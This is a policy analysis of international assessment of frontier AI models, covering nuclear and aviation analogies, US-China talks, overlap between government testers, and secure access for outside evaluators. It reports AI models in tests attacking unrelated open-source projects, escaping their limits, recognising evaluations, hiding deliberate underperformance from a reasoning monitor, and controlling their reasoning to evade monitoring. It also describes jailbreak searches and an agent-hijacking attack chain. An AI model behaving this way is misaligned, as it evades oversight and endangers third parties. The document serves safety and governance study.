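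Rival states have worked together on a survey before. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI in May 2024. Such a report can give American and Chinese officials the same evidence, but only what developers and institutes have chosen to publish.

### An atomic agency for AI

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects nuclear plants. Like the IAEA, it would set safety standards, check that countries keep to them, and help spread the benefits of the technology. Belfield would build it up in stages:

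1. National institutes evaluate the newest models.
2. They share data and test models together through their network.
3. Governments turn what the institutes have learned into common standards at international AI summits.
4. The agency monitors compliance, at first by comparing companies' published promises with what independent testers find.
5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres and check that nobody has tampered with the chips.

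Auditors could do some of the monitoring remotely. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't return a solution in time may be running a training job that the company hasn't declared. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, which helps protect the company's secrets.

Countries would join to get chips. Under a companion treaty, members would refuse to export large numbers of the most advanced AI chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does something similar for nuclear material. Belfield thinks chips might be easier to control than nuclear material, since many steps in making chips depend on only one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' list has at least six manufacturers.

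The agency could learn from remote checks that someone is training a large model, but not how dangerous the model is. Somebody would still have to test it, and Belfield leaves most of the testing to national institutes and other independent evaluators. Inspections would also be slow to start. The IAEA didn't have its model agreement on them until thirteen years after its founding, and at that pace an AI agency founded in 2027 would start inspecting data centres in 2040.

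### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Critics object that AI, unlike uranium, is software that people can copy. Belfield replies that training it still requires physical infrastructure. By 2030, he writes, the largest training run could need 5 gigawatts of power and tens of millions of chips, which would be very hard to hide.

This is a good reply about training models, but it helps little once they have been trained. After Z.ai put the weights of GLM-5.2 online, no inspector could get them back. The reply also assumes that only the largest training runs produce dangerous models. Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms made smaller runs sufficient. Chinese developers have worked under American chip controls since 2022, yet their downloadable models trail closed ones by only a short time on cyber tasks. This is some evidence against his assumption.

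Models are also coming out faster than Belfield expected. Anthropic released three Mythos models between April and September 2026, whereas Belfield expected a new generation of models every one or two years, which would leave time for monitoring.

The most serious difference is that a nuclear inspector can compare the uranium a plant has declared with the uranium that is there, while someone assessing a new model doesn't know in advance what there is to find. Even AISI did not expect any 2026 model to solve Zero Energy, and two did. An agency enforcing standards written two years earlier might certify a model as compliant and miss what made it dangerous.

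China and the United States have started to describe the dangers of frontier AI in similar terms, which weakens another common criticism of joint assessment. Critics said that AI had nothing comparable to the leading states' agreement in 1957 that nuclear technology was dangerous. But China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 now names models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. American developers worry about the same things. The two countries may still disagree about how likely these dangers are.

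However, Belfield doubts that China would be in the agency. He sees an advantage in including every leading AI state, because each would have less reason to undercut the others on safety. But he expects American hostility to China, Chinese anger at the chip controls and fear of Chinese espionage to make China's membership difficult, and thinks an agency of American allies is more likely. So this proposal would probably leave out the rival whose models American officials most want to know about.

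Offering chips might not persuade China to join later either. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it can buy under licence, while it builds its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thinks Chinese chips are many years behind, but a country that already turns down some of the chips on offer is unlikely to accept foreign inspectors in return for more.

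### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would check whether each country's own rules and regulators meet an international standard, and certify the countries that pass. It would not have to inspect any models. Members could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.

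GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* bases its proposal on the International Civil Aviation Organization and its maritime counterpart. The aviation body checks whether a country supervises its airlines properly and leaves the airlines themselves to that country's regulator. A similar arrangement for AI would suit rival states better than inspections of each other's models, because Chinese officials would never have access to an American model and the American government would still be the only one giving orders to American companies.

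Neither the United States nor China would obviously pass a joint assessment. The United States has an active testing centre, but developers don't have to use it before deployment. China has binding rules, some of which apply before launch, but they cover only companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China. The Chinese framework that names the more alarming risks is only guidance, and the rules give independent evaluators no continuing role inside a developer. A standard that both countries already met would have to be very weak. A stricter one might give both a reason to improve, provided that they took part.

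An import ban would also be hard to carry out against the United States. Companies everywhere use American models to write software, design products and answer customers. If the organisation refused to certify the United States, a member such as Japan would have to work out which of its imports contained American AI and then do without them. A ban is a far more credible threat against a small country that wants to attract developers by having no rules. Deterring such countries would be useful, but they don't build most of today's frontier models.

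The proposal also covers only civilian AI. The National Security Agency uses Mythos in cyber operations, and other countries would learn nothing about that use from a certificate for American civilian regulation.

### What rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues ask a narrower question, which is what kinds of safety research rivals could do together without helping each other too much. One of their historical examples is from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The United States gained from a safer Soviet arsenal, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked.

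Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of research by how dangerous it would be for rivals to work on them together. Joint research could advance AI capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. Protocols, meaning written rules and good practice, and ways of verifying claims about AI systems look easier to share. Infrastructure and evaluations look harder, though the researchers don't think rivals should avoid sharing them altogether.

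Evaluations are harder because a good test can help people build models as well as check them. Testers try to draw out a model's best performance, and the techniques they use may improve any model. Telling a model to "think step by step" began as such a technique, and some developers now build it into their systems. A state that wants a dangerous capability can also use a precise test of it as a target. A test of cyberattacks on a power grid could reveal how the grid works.

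The risk therefore depends on what the two sides exchange. The table goes roughly from the safest item to the most dangerous. The last two rows go a little beyond what Bucknall and colleagues discuss:

| What one side gives the other | What a rival could gain |
|---|---|
| Rules for logging, scoring and reporting | Very little |
| General testing software, such as Inspect | Very little, since it is already free |
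| Tests of dangerous capabilities | A way to measure progress towards them |
| Techniques for drawing out top performance | Better results from its own models |
| Detailed records of what a model did | Working methods of attack |
| Access to an unreleased model | Use of its capabilities, and a chance to study or tamper with it |

The upper rows of the table involve exchanging methods, and the last row involves exchanging models. A government can exchange methods without considering whether to exchange models. For example, the United States and China could agree on a test, run it separately on their own countries' models, and tell each other the results. Whether testers could work on a rival's model without learning how to copy it depends on how secure the testing methods are.

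A joint assessment with rivals would work better for loss of control than for offensive cyber capability. If a Chinese model tends to break out of its test environment, it endangers its own developer first, so China has good reason to run an agreed test honestly and fix what it finds. The same is true for the United States, where OpenAI's agents have already escaped their limits several times. But each government may want its own models to be good at cyberattacks, and won't want the other to know how good they are. A joint assessment should therefore probably start with loss of control, although cyberattacks are the more familiar danger.

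### From the incident channel to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The talks became more practical on 20 September 2026, when Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and the two sides discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the talks went ahead despite rivalry and accusations of AI theft.

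A few days later in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up the incident channel and hold a regular dialogue. The White House said the two sides would meet for the dialogue by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said the dialogue was meant for exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI.

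The channel would be useful if an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whom AFP quotes in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such a break-in was not a deliberate attack. But an investor quoted in the same report asks what counts as an "incident" and who will be at each end of the line. The Medicare case had the same weak points, and a day and a half is too long for a warning between nuclear powers to go unread.

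In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent came closer to the subject of risk assessment. He said the United States expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before their release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is an exchange of methods, which falls in the upper rows of the table. He did not offer China access to any model or a say in any release. Still, the offer to discuss testing with China was a notable change, because less than two months earlier the White House had tried to make Britain's testers wait their turn.

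Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Reuters reported that Bessent, speaking afterwards about military AI, said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details. It is not known whether the two sides have exchanged any testing methods.

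The rivalry continued throughout. Two days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. After the summit, Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks was for American developers to stay ahead. If he is right about those models, the United States has a strong interest in knowing what the next ones can do.

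### Cheating, theft and weak standards

One objection to any agreement with a rival is that the rival may cheat. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work in practice. In a joint assessment, a Chinese institute could report a reassuring score for a model it had never tested, or test a safer version than the one in use.

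Cheating matters less if the two sides exchange only testing methods, because each side can check for itself whether a method works. An American tester can run a Chinese test on an American model and see whether it finds anything. Results are harder to check if the model is closed. CAISI could check a Chinese score for an open model such as GLM-5.2 within weeks, but China can't do the same for a closed American model. An exchange of scores would therefore require more trust from China than from the United States, at least while Chinese developers keep publishing their weights.

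For closed models on either side, governments would need what Bucknall and colleagues call verifiable audits, which let an outsider confirm that the reported results are accurate. The technology for these audits is immature, and a rival that helped to develop it might build in a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues propose developing it in the open and paying people who find flaws. That seems sensible, but it won't produce anything that two governments that distrust each other can rely on next year.

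Theft is a stronger objection, but it applies mainly to sharing models, and Bessent's offer does not require that risk. The techniques for getting a model's best performance are the part of an exchange that should worry Americans, and Americans can withhold them.

A broad agreement may also end up weak. Bucknall and colleagues warn that national interests can take over standard-setting and make it less scientific. Trade rules could make this worse, because a World Trade Organization agreement requires countries to use international standards in place of their own to prevent favouritism. If a weak international test for AI became the standard, a country with a stricter test might have to defend it against claims that it is a barrier to trade. Bucknall and colleagues add that most important standards bodies still work well, and that Chinese misuse of them is the exception.

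Allies can reduce this danger by keeping their own, more demanding cooperation separate. Belfield writes that the international AI summits already had two tracks, a large one that included China and a smaller one for American allies. The network could likewise test unreleased models among its members while a wider group that includes China agrees on a few basic methods. The wider agreement should set a minimum and explicitly allow members to do more.

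### American opposition and the G20

The Trump administration opposes international AI bodies on principle. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation". Stan (2026) reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that a White House official said in September that the United States would press members of the G20, the group of major economies, not to create new bodies to oversee AI. An international agency could hardly assess American models over American objections, since American companies supply most of the models and many of the chips.

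The administration is clearly less opposed to deals with Beijing than to global institutions, so supporters of joint assessment could build on the US-China talks. But a bilateral arrangement would leave out every other country. Australia, for example, would learn nothing about an AI agent in its own Medicare portal from a private channel between Washington and Beijing. The G7's "trusted partners" scheme had the opposite limitation, because it was meant to strengthen allies against China.

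The G20 includes both rivals and many of the countries that their models affect, but so far it has mostly discussed growth. In September it agreed on emerging-technology principles that aim to speed up innovation and investment, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026) reports that G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. AI is one of the three main subjects, along with deregulation and energy, but the American hosts have cut the agenda and want less regulation in general. A decision in Miami to assess frontier models jointly would be very surprising.

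Britain takes over the presidency in 2027, and Burnham has promised to put AI at the top of the agenda. Britain also coordinates the network of institutes, so it could share what the network has learned about testing with a group that includes China and India. The United States would still be a member and could block a new oversight body. Members could more easily agree on a common definition of an AI incident, because that needs no new body and gives nobody access to a model. Each member could also name one office to receive incident reports, which Washington and Beijing will have to do anyway for their own channel to work.

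## Whether a second assessor finds what the first one misses

Adding another assessor, whether an ally, a non-profit or an international body, takes time and gives more people access to the model. It makes people safer only if that assessor finds dangers that the home government's review missed. Even a very good assessor adds little if it tends to miss the same dangers as the home government.

### How much the overlap matters

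Suppose a model has 100 serious flaws, and an American review misses 40 of them while a British review misses 50. If the two reviews are independent, the British team finds half of the 40 flaws the Americans missed, and the other 20 get past both. If the British team instead misses 80% of those 40, it finds only 8 of them and 32 get past both, even though it still finds 50 flaws in total.

The share of flaws that both reviews miss is the share that the home review misses, multiplied by the share of those misses that the other review also misses. The other reviewer's overall success rate doesn't appear in the formula, so a weaker reviewer can be more useful than a stronger one:

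| British review | Flaws it finds | New flaws among them | Flaws that both reviews miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the American review | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Similar blind spots | 50 | 8 | 32 |
| Weaker, with different blind spots | 30 | 16 | 24 |

The figures are invented, since nobody has published such rates for a real model, but they give a standard for comparing other options. If an extra month let the American reviewers find ten more flaws, that would be better than adding a British team with similar blind spots.

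Overlap can also mislead people about how many flaws remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The same method can estimate the total number of flaws by multiplying the number each team found and dividing by the number both found. Suppose a model has 100 flaws, and one team finds 60 and the other 50. If the reviews are independent, 30 of those flaws are found by both teams, and 60 × 50 / 30 gives the right total of 100. If the teams have similar blind spots and both find 42 of the same flaws, the estimate falls to about 71. Together they have found 68, so officials would think three flaws were left when there were 32. Nearly complete agreement may therefore mean that both teams were thorough or that they missed the same flaws.

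### What makes two reviews alike

Institutes increasingly use the same tools. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes, and evaluators in the United States, use AISI's testing software, Inspect. Sharing software saves money and makes results easier to compare, and it doesn't oblige anyone to run the same tests. But institutes may copy each other's settings too. For one set of cyber tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) so that it can compare them over time. AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this limit understates what models can do. If other institutes used the same limit, they would underestimate the models too.

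Developers' guidance can have a similar effect. OpenAI says it will recommend security controls to outside partners who run higher-risk tests on Astra. There is good reason for them, since OpenAI models reached the public internet and went beyond their intended limits in several cyber tests, including AISI's own. But if every tester blocks internet access in the same way, none of them will see what the model does when it has access.

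Giving assessors the same access probably does more than either to make their reviews alike. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the model, says Apollo Research had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning on only two of them. AISI could not complete its tests of whether Astra evades monitoring while working as an agent, and said limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. Another institute working to the same launch date might well have to leave out the same slow tests.

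The search for jailbreaks in Astra suggests that better access can help more than extra reviewers. Four private organisations tested the safeguards through the same kind of interface, and OpenAI judged that none of them had found a jailbreak that met its own severity criteria. OpenAI's automated searches, which could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard rules, did find new jailbreaks, and the company then protected against them. The comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI may have dealt with the worst jailbreaks before the private teams looked. Still, because the four teams had the same access and were judged by the same criteria, their results are much weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

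Every assessor can also miss the same problem if the model recognises tests and behaves better in them. Apollo found signs in Astra's reasoning that it knew it was being tested in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo therefore did not treat the low rates of bad behaviour it saw as substantial evidence in either direction.

OpenAI also instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra was following instructions, this is evidence that it can hide deliberate failure, but not that it tends to do so. Still, a second government that tested the same model through the same interface would have little chance of noticing such behaviour if the first had not.

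### What AISI found, and who already knew

AISI's published results are the best evidence on what a foreign assessor adds. In most cases the developer had already reported something similar. It is harder to say what the US government knew, because CAISI stopped publishing reports on some systems. CAISI doesn't appear to have published a counterpart to any of the AISI results below, though it may have reached the same findings in private.

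*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes AISI's April test of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

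Anthropic had already announced that the model was too dangerous for general release, and the National Security Agency was using it. AISI did not discover the danger, but it gave everyone else a measurement of it independent of the company selling the model.

AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. Chance alone could produce a difference that large. If two institutes each gave a model ten attempts and its true success rate was 45%, their results would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The improvement was probably real in this case, because the newer version also solved a harder range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one had never solved it. As AISI points out, a later version of the same model can change the estimate. So if an American and a British institute disagree about a model, they should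 check that they tested the same version before anyone accuses either of missing something.

AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra for supply-chain attacks comes closer to a finding that the first assessor had missed. These attacks tamper with software that other people build on. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and other AI models simulated the outside world. According to the system card, Astra attacked open-source projects unrelated to its task in 60 of 499 runs (12%).

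Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI later found Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the system card came out, which may explain why the later figure for Astra is so much higher.

Astra looked considerably more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol on AISI's test, but much safer on the test OpenAI ran itself, where it never attacked the systems around its task.

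OpenAI based its test on the attack on Hugging Face, while AISI based its test on cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. A developer that has just had one kind of accident naturally looks for that kind again, and an outsider who starts from another accident can find a different problem.

The result has important weaknesses as evidence of danger. When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, the attacks recorded in the system card fell to 2 in 500 runs. Astra also often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had worked out that nothing was real, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would behave outside a simulation. On the other hand, Astra often asked for permission, received an automated reply telling it to use its judgement, and sometimes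 went ahead even though it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

This shows that an outside assessor can find something the developer's test misses, but not that the assessor has to be foreign. No one has described AISI using any secret British knowledge, and CAISI or a non-profit could have built the same simulation from the same public incidents.

AISI's results on Zero Energy, the range it had expected to last well beyond 2026, mainly confirmed OpenAI's own assessment. OpenAI had classed Astra as Critical three months earlier, and AISI's results support that rating for both Astra models, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. But OpenAI's experts had tested Astra against single targets, a browser and an operating system, while AISI used a range with separate corporate, management and research domains and no route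 planted by its designers.

Help Net Security lists limits besides the missing defenders and the faulty starting position. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, the software lacked the latest patches, and the network had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. An American security company, SpecterOps, helped build the test, so it wasn't entirely foreign.

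AISI and OpenAI agreed about Astra's reasoning. AISI found that Astra could obey a restriction on what its written reasoning contained in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's tests also showed that Astra had more control over its reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor. Because the two teams used different tests, their shared finding is less likely to come from a quirk in one test.

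AISI noticed another problem that OpenAI might easily have overlooked. Outsiders usually get a summary of Astra's reasoning instead of the full text, and in long cyber tests up to 80% of the summaries were missing. OpenAI's staff can read the reasoning itself, so they have less reason to notice when a summary is missing.

An outside assessor sometimes finds less than the developer does. Irregular tested Astra in sandboxes without internet access and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it had broken out of a browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and after another 12 hours it had adapted the attack to the official release. Irregular and OpenAI may define "hardened" slightly differently, but a government that relied on Irregular's report alone might have thought the model less dangerous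 than it was.

### Flaws that developers fixed

Government testers also look for flaws in safeguards, and a developer can often fix these before release. A British minister told Parliament in March 2026 that AISI had found a "large number" of vulnerabilities, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic then dealt with before launch, according to Westminster Brief. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the number in the dozens.

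The New York Times reported in the spring that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. The institute's testers took about six hours to get hacking advice out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI shares such findings with the companies, and the safeguards seem to be improving. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of forbidden request, rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models.

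CAISI has found flaws that a developer missed, too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that in July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two unknown vulnerabilities. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI at first thought that the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but it then combined the flaws with a weakness specific to AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. Recognizing that the flaws were serious required knowledge of both ordinary computer security and AI agents.

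These cases are good evidence that developers' own reviews leave flaws for government testers to find, but almost no evidence of whether British and American testers find different ones. The public statements are consistent with their findings overlapping almost completely or not at all. If AISI reported 40 flaws in a model, the British review would have added two if CAISI had already reported 38 of them, and all 40 if CAISI had reported none.

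Both governments may have missed the jailbreak that led to the June export ban. Each reportedly had early access to Fable 5, but the warning came from a researcher at Amazon. Either government may have found the jailbreak first and told only Anthropic. If neither did, a researcher at another company found what both governments missed, and adding an allied government as a second assessor made no difference in this case.

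### The joint tests of 2024

The American and British institutes came closest to a direct comparison of two assessors in late 2024, when they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release. Each ran its own tests in areas such as cyber capability and software development, and they published the results together.

Their findings on o1 differed. It did better than the best earlier model in the comparison on the American institute's cyber challenges, but worse on the British institute's, some of which were private. An official who read only the American results would have seen progress in offensive capability that the British results did not show. Neither institute had made a mistake, because they had used different challenges.

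This suggests that two government reviews of one model don't simply duplicate each other. But the institutes planned the work together and consulted each other, so we can't tell from the tests what each would have missed on its own. The models were also far weaker at cyberattacks than those of 2026, and neither institute was looking for agents that break out of their test environment.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

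Aviation has a longer record of foreign regulators relying on a home government's assessment. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, and other countries' regulators relied largely on the FAA's work when they accepted the aircraft. The aircraft had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the nose down repeatedly if a single sensor gave a faulty reading. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

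China grounded the aircraft the day after the Ethiopian crash, the European Union a day later, and the United States a day after that. In April 2019 the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, with experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including China's. The review reported in October that the documents Boeing had submitted did not evaluate MCAS as a complete function and that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

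The comparison with AI holds best for the original approval. Several governments had approved the aircraft, but most of them had relied on the same review, which had itself relied heavily on the manufacturer. As in the calculation above, a regulator that only reads the home reviewer's file misses nearly everything the home reviewer missed. Mutual recognition of AI tests would carry the same risk. If Japan accepted CAISI's results without running its own tests, it would save money, but it would also miss any flaw that CAISI had overlooked.

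The groundings are weaker evidence for foreign review than they seem. Foreign regulators acted before the FAA, but they hadn't found the software fault before the crashes, and China grounded the aircraft with little technical evidence about the cause of the Ethiopian crash. They stopped flights sooner after the second crash because they accepted less risk than the FAA did. That difference is valuable too, but nobody knows whether a full European review in 2017 would have caught the fault.

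The comparison with aviation fails at several points. A regulator can ban an aircraft from its country's airspace, but blocking a model from the Australian market would not have protected Australia from an agent running at OpenAI. AISI also lacks the legal powers that aviation regulators have over what they certify, and it doesn't receive detailed design documents as they do. Investigators could trace the crashes to a particular function, which Boeing then changed, but a developer that blocks one jailbreak can't be sure it has blocked similar ones.

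The later stage of the case is more encouraging for joint work. Although China and the United States were already in a trade dispute, their experts reviewed the aircraft together, and the group publicly criticised the FAA. The regulators then decided separately when to let the aircraft fly again. The FAA did so in November 2020, and the European regulator in January 2021, after its own flight tests. They could share evidence without agreeing on what risk was acceptable. However, that review came after crashes that killed 346 people. If an AI model were assessed before release, there would be no such disaster to put pressure on a reluctant government or company to open its files.

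### The comparison nobody has published

No published study seems to compare a home and a foreign review of the same frontier model with equal access. For that, both institutes would need to test the same version for the same length of time and write down their findings before seeing each other's. The 2024 tests nearly met the first two conditions, but the institutes worked together. In 2026 AISI and CAISI probably tested several of the same models, but most of the public results are from AISI.

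The published record therefore offers stronger support for adding an assessor with different tests or deeper access than for adding one because it is foreign. A foreign government is most likely to be worth adding when it knows something the home reviewer doesn't, such as the technical traces of the attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions.

Some of the missing evidence may already exist. AISI has a list of the vulnerabilities it reported to developers, and the developers know which of those CAISI or their own staff had already reported. They could publish the counts without describing any of the vulnerabilities.

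## Whether outsiders can test a model without spreading its capabilities

An assessor who finds new dangers in a model could also lose it, misuse it or give away its secrets. Lutnick's June directive addressed this risk by barring foreigners from Anthropic's models altogether. The ban was broader than necessary, because a tester can leak four things, and most kinds of participation put only some of them at risk.

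### Four kinds of leak

The model's weights are the worst thing to lose, because the developer can't get them back. Meta lost control of its LLaMA model's weights in 2023, after giving the model to approved outside researchers. Hurel and colleagues report that the full model then appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing system. Outside testers of closed models usually work through an API, so they don't receive a copy of the weights as the LLaMA researchers did.

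People can also misuse a tester's access to the model. A tester might use a version without safeguards to plan a real attack, or a thief might steal the tester's password and do the same. The developer can stop this by closing the account, but only once it notices.

Testers also learn how to draw out dangerous behaviour. They collect jailbreaks, prompts and training examples that undo a model's refusals. A developer can block one jailbreak, but someone who understands the technique may be able to adapt it to another company's model.

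Test findings vary in how much they could help an attacker. An attacker can learn little from a score beyond which model is worth misusing, but a full record of a cyber test may contain a working attack.

| What the outsider does | Weights | Use of the model | Ways to draw out dangerous behaviour | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hears a warning | No | No | No | Conclusion only |
| Sees the results | No | No | Only if the records include prompts | Yes |
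| Supplies a test for someone else to run | No | No | No | Usually just a score |
| Runs tests through an API | Not directly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Runs tests with access to the model's internals | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has a say in release | No | No | No | Whatever evidence it reads |

The table's entry is "not directly" because someone can train a second model to imitate the first one's answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with automated queries. According to Hurel and colleagues, the allegation concerned abuse of OpenAI's ordinary API. Any large customer could try this, so a few trusted testers probably add little to the risk. The answers testers get may be more valuable to a thief, though, because they come from a model with its safeguards off.

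### Three levels of access

In their January 2026 paper on outside testing, Charnock and colleagues define three access levels. Each level sets how much of the model testers can reach, how much the developer tells them and how long they have to test it.

At the first level, black-box access, testers send requests and read the answers. They can also read the model's written reasoning, switch off its filters and try a version without refusal training. The developer tells them which topics it left out of the training data and what safeguards it uses. Testers get at least 20 business days. They can find obvious dangers, but they can try only a tiny share of all possible requests, so they can offer only basic assurance. Charnock and colleagues think this is enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. The weights stay with the developer, so protecting the model mainly means controlling who can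 use the account.

Grey-box access, the second level, also lets testers train the model further on their own data and see the probability it assigned to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer 1% of the time. A black-box tester who asks ten times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, while a grey-box tester can read the 1% directly. Further training shows what the model could do if someone removed its refusals, which gives a more reliable upper limit on its abilities. Charnock and colleagues recommend this level for models that are much more capable than their predecessors. However, the probabilities can reveal the model's size and parts of its design, and the testers' training data could help an attacker if it leaked.

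White-box access lets testers read and alter the model's internal calculations, and gives them the developer's full internal test reports. It offers the best chance of catching a model that fails a test on purpose, as Astra did when OpenAI instructed it to. It has proved the most useful kind of access for finding hidden behaviour in open models, but Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried it on a closed model. Testers might be able to reconstruct parts of the model from what they see, so they should work on the developer's premises or through an API that keeps the weights on the developer's servers.

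Hurel and colleagues use the same three labels but define them differently. They include the weights themselves in the third level and put the model's raw reasoning in the second level instead of the first. A developer that promised a government "level three" access could therefore mean a remote view of the model's calculations, while the government expected the weights. An agreement should list exactly what the testers get.

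### Ways to protect the model and the tests

Testing on the developer's premises protects the weights and the written records. Companies in other industries use document rooms, escorts and staff screening for sensitive inspections, and they can ban wireless connections on visitors' devices. But the developer can watch the visitors' tests, which is a problem for a government whose tests contain secrets.

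A secure enclave, which is hardware that lets code run on data its operator cannot read, could protect both sides. The developer would load the model, the government would load its test, and the enclave would release only a result that both had agreed to share. Britain could run a test based on the attack on its Department for Work and Pensions without showing Anthropic the test or seeing the weights of Anthropic's model. The technology isn't ready for routine use on frontier models. Charnock and colleagues note that all parties have to be online at the same time, and that such tools probably need to become more efficient for large computations. If the enclave releases only a score, the testers also can't read what the model did to work out why it failed.

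Vetting staff makes deliberate theft less likely. Developers can also give each tester only the access their task needs, log what they do, and close their accounts automatically when the test ends. Even with these measures, a trustworthy tester can still make a mistake.

Testers can also share results without sharing methods. When they find a jailbreak, they can give the developer the details and tell everyone else only the conclusion. The most limited version is a yes-or-no statement. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once confirmed to METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. AISI could tell Australia that its findings agreed with CAISI's without sending either set. Australia would learn something useful, but it would have to trust AISI.

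### The RUSI proposals

Hurel and colleagues, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI, consulted 39 experts on how to give third parties secure access to closed models. They rate how much each kind of access adds to risks such as theft, tampering and accidental exposure. They rank permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous and ordinary querying as one of the least dangerous. The ratings are expert judgements, and some of the threats are still hypothetical.

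Their proposed controls cover the whole period of access:

- Before a test, the evaluator passes a security check, and the developer grants only the access that the test requires.
- During it, the developer logs sessions, and testers sign in with hardware keys. Their contract bans them from recording answers in order to copy the model.
- If testers discover a dangerous capability, they tell the developer within an agreed number of hours.
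- Afterwards, access expires automatically and the testers destroy the data they no longer need.

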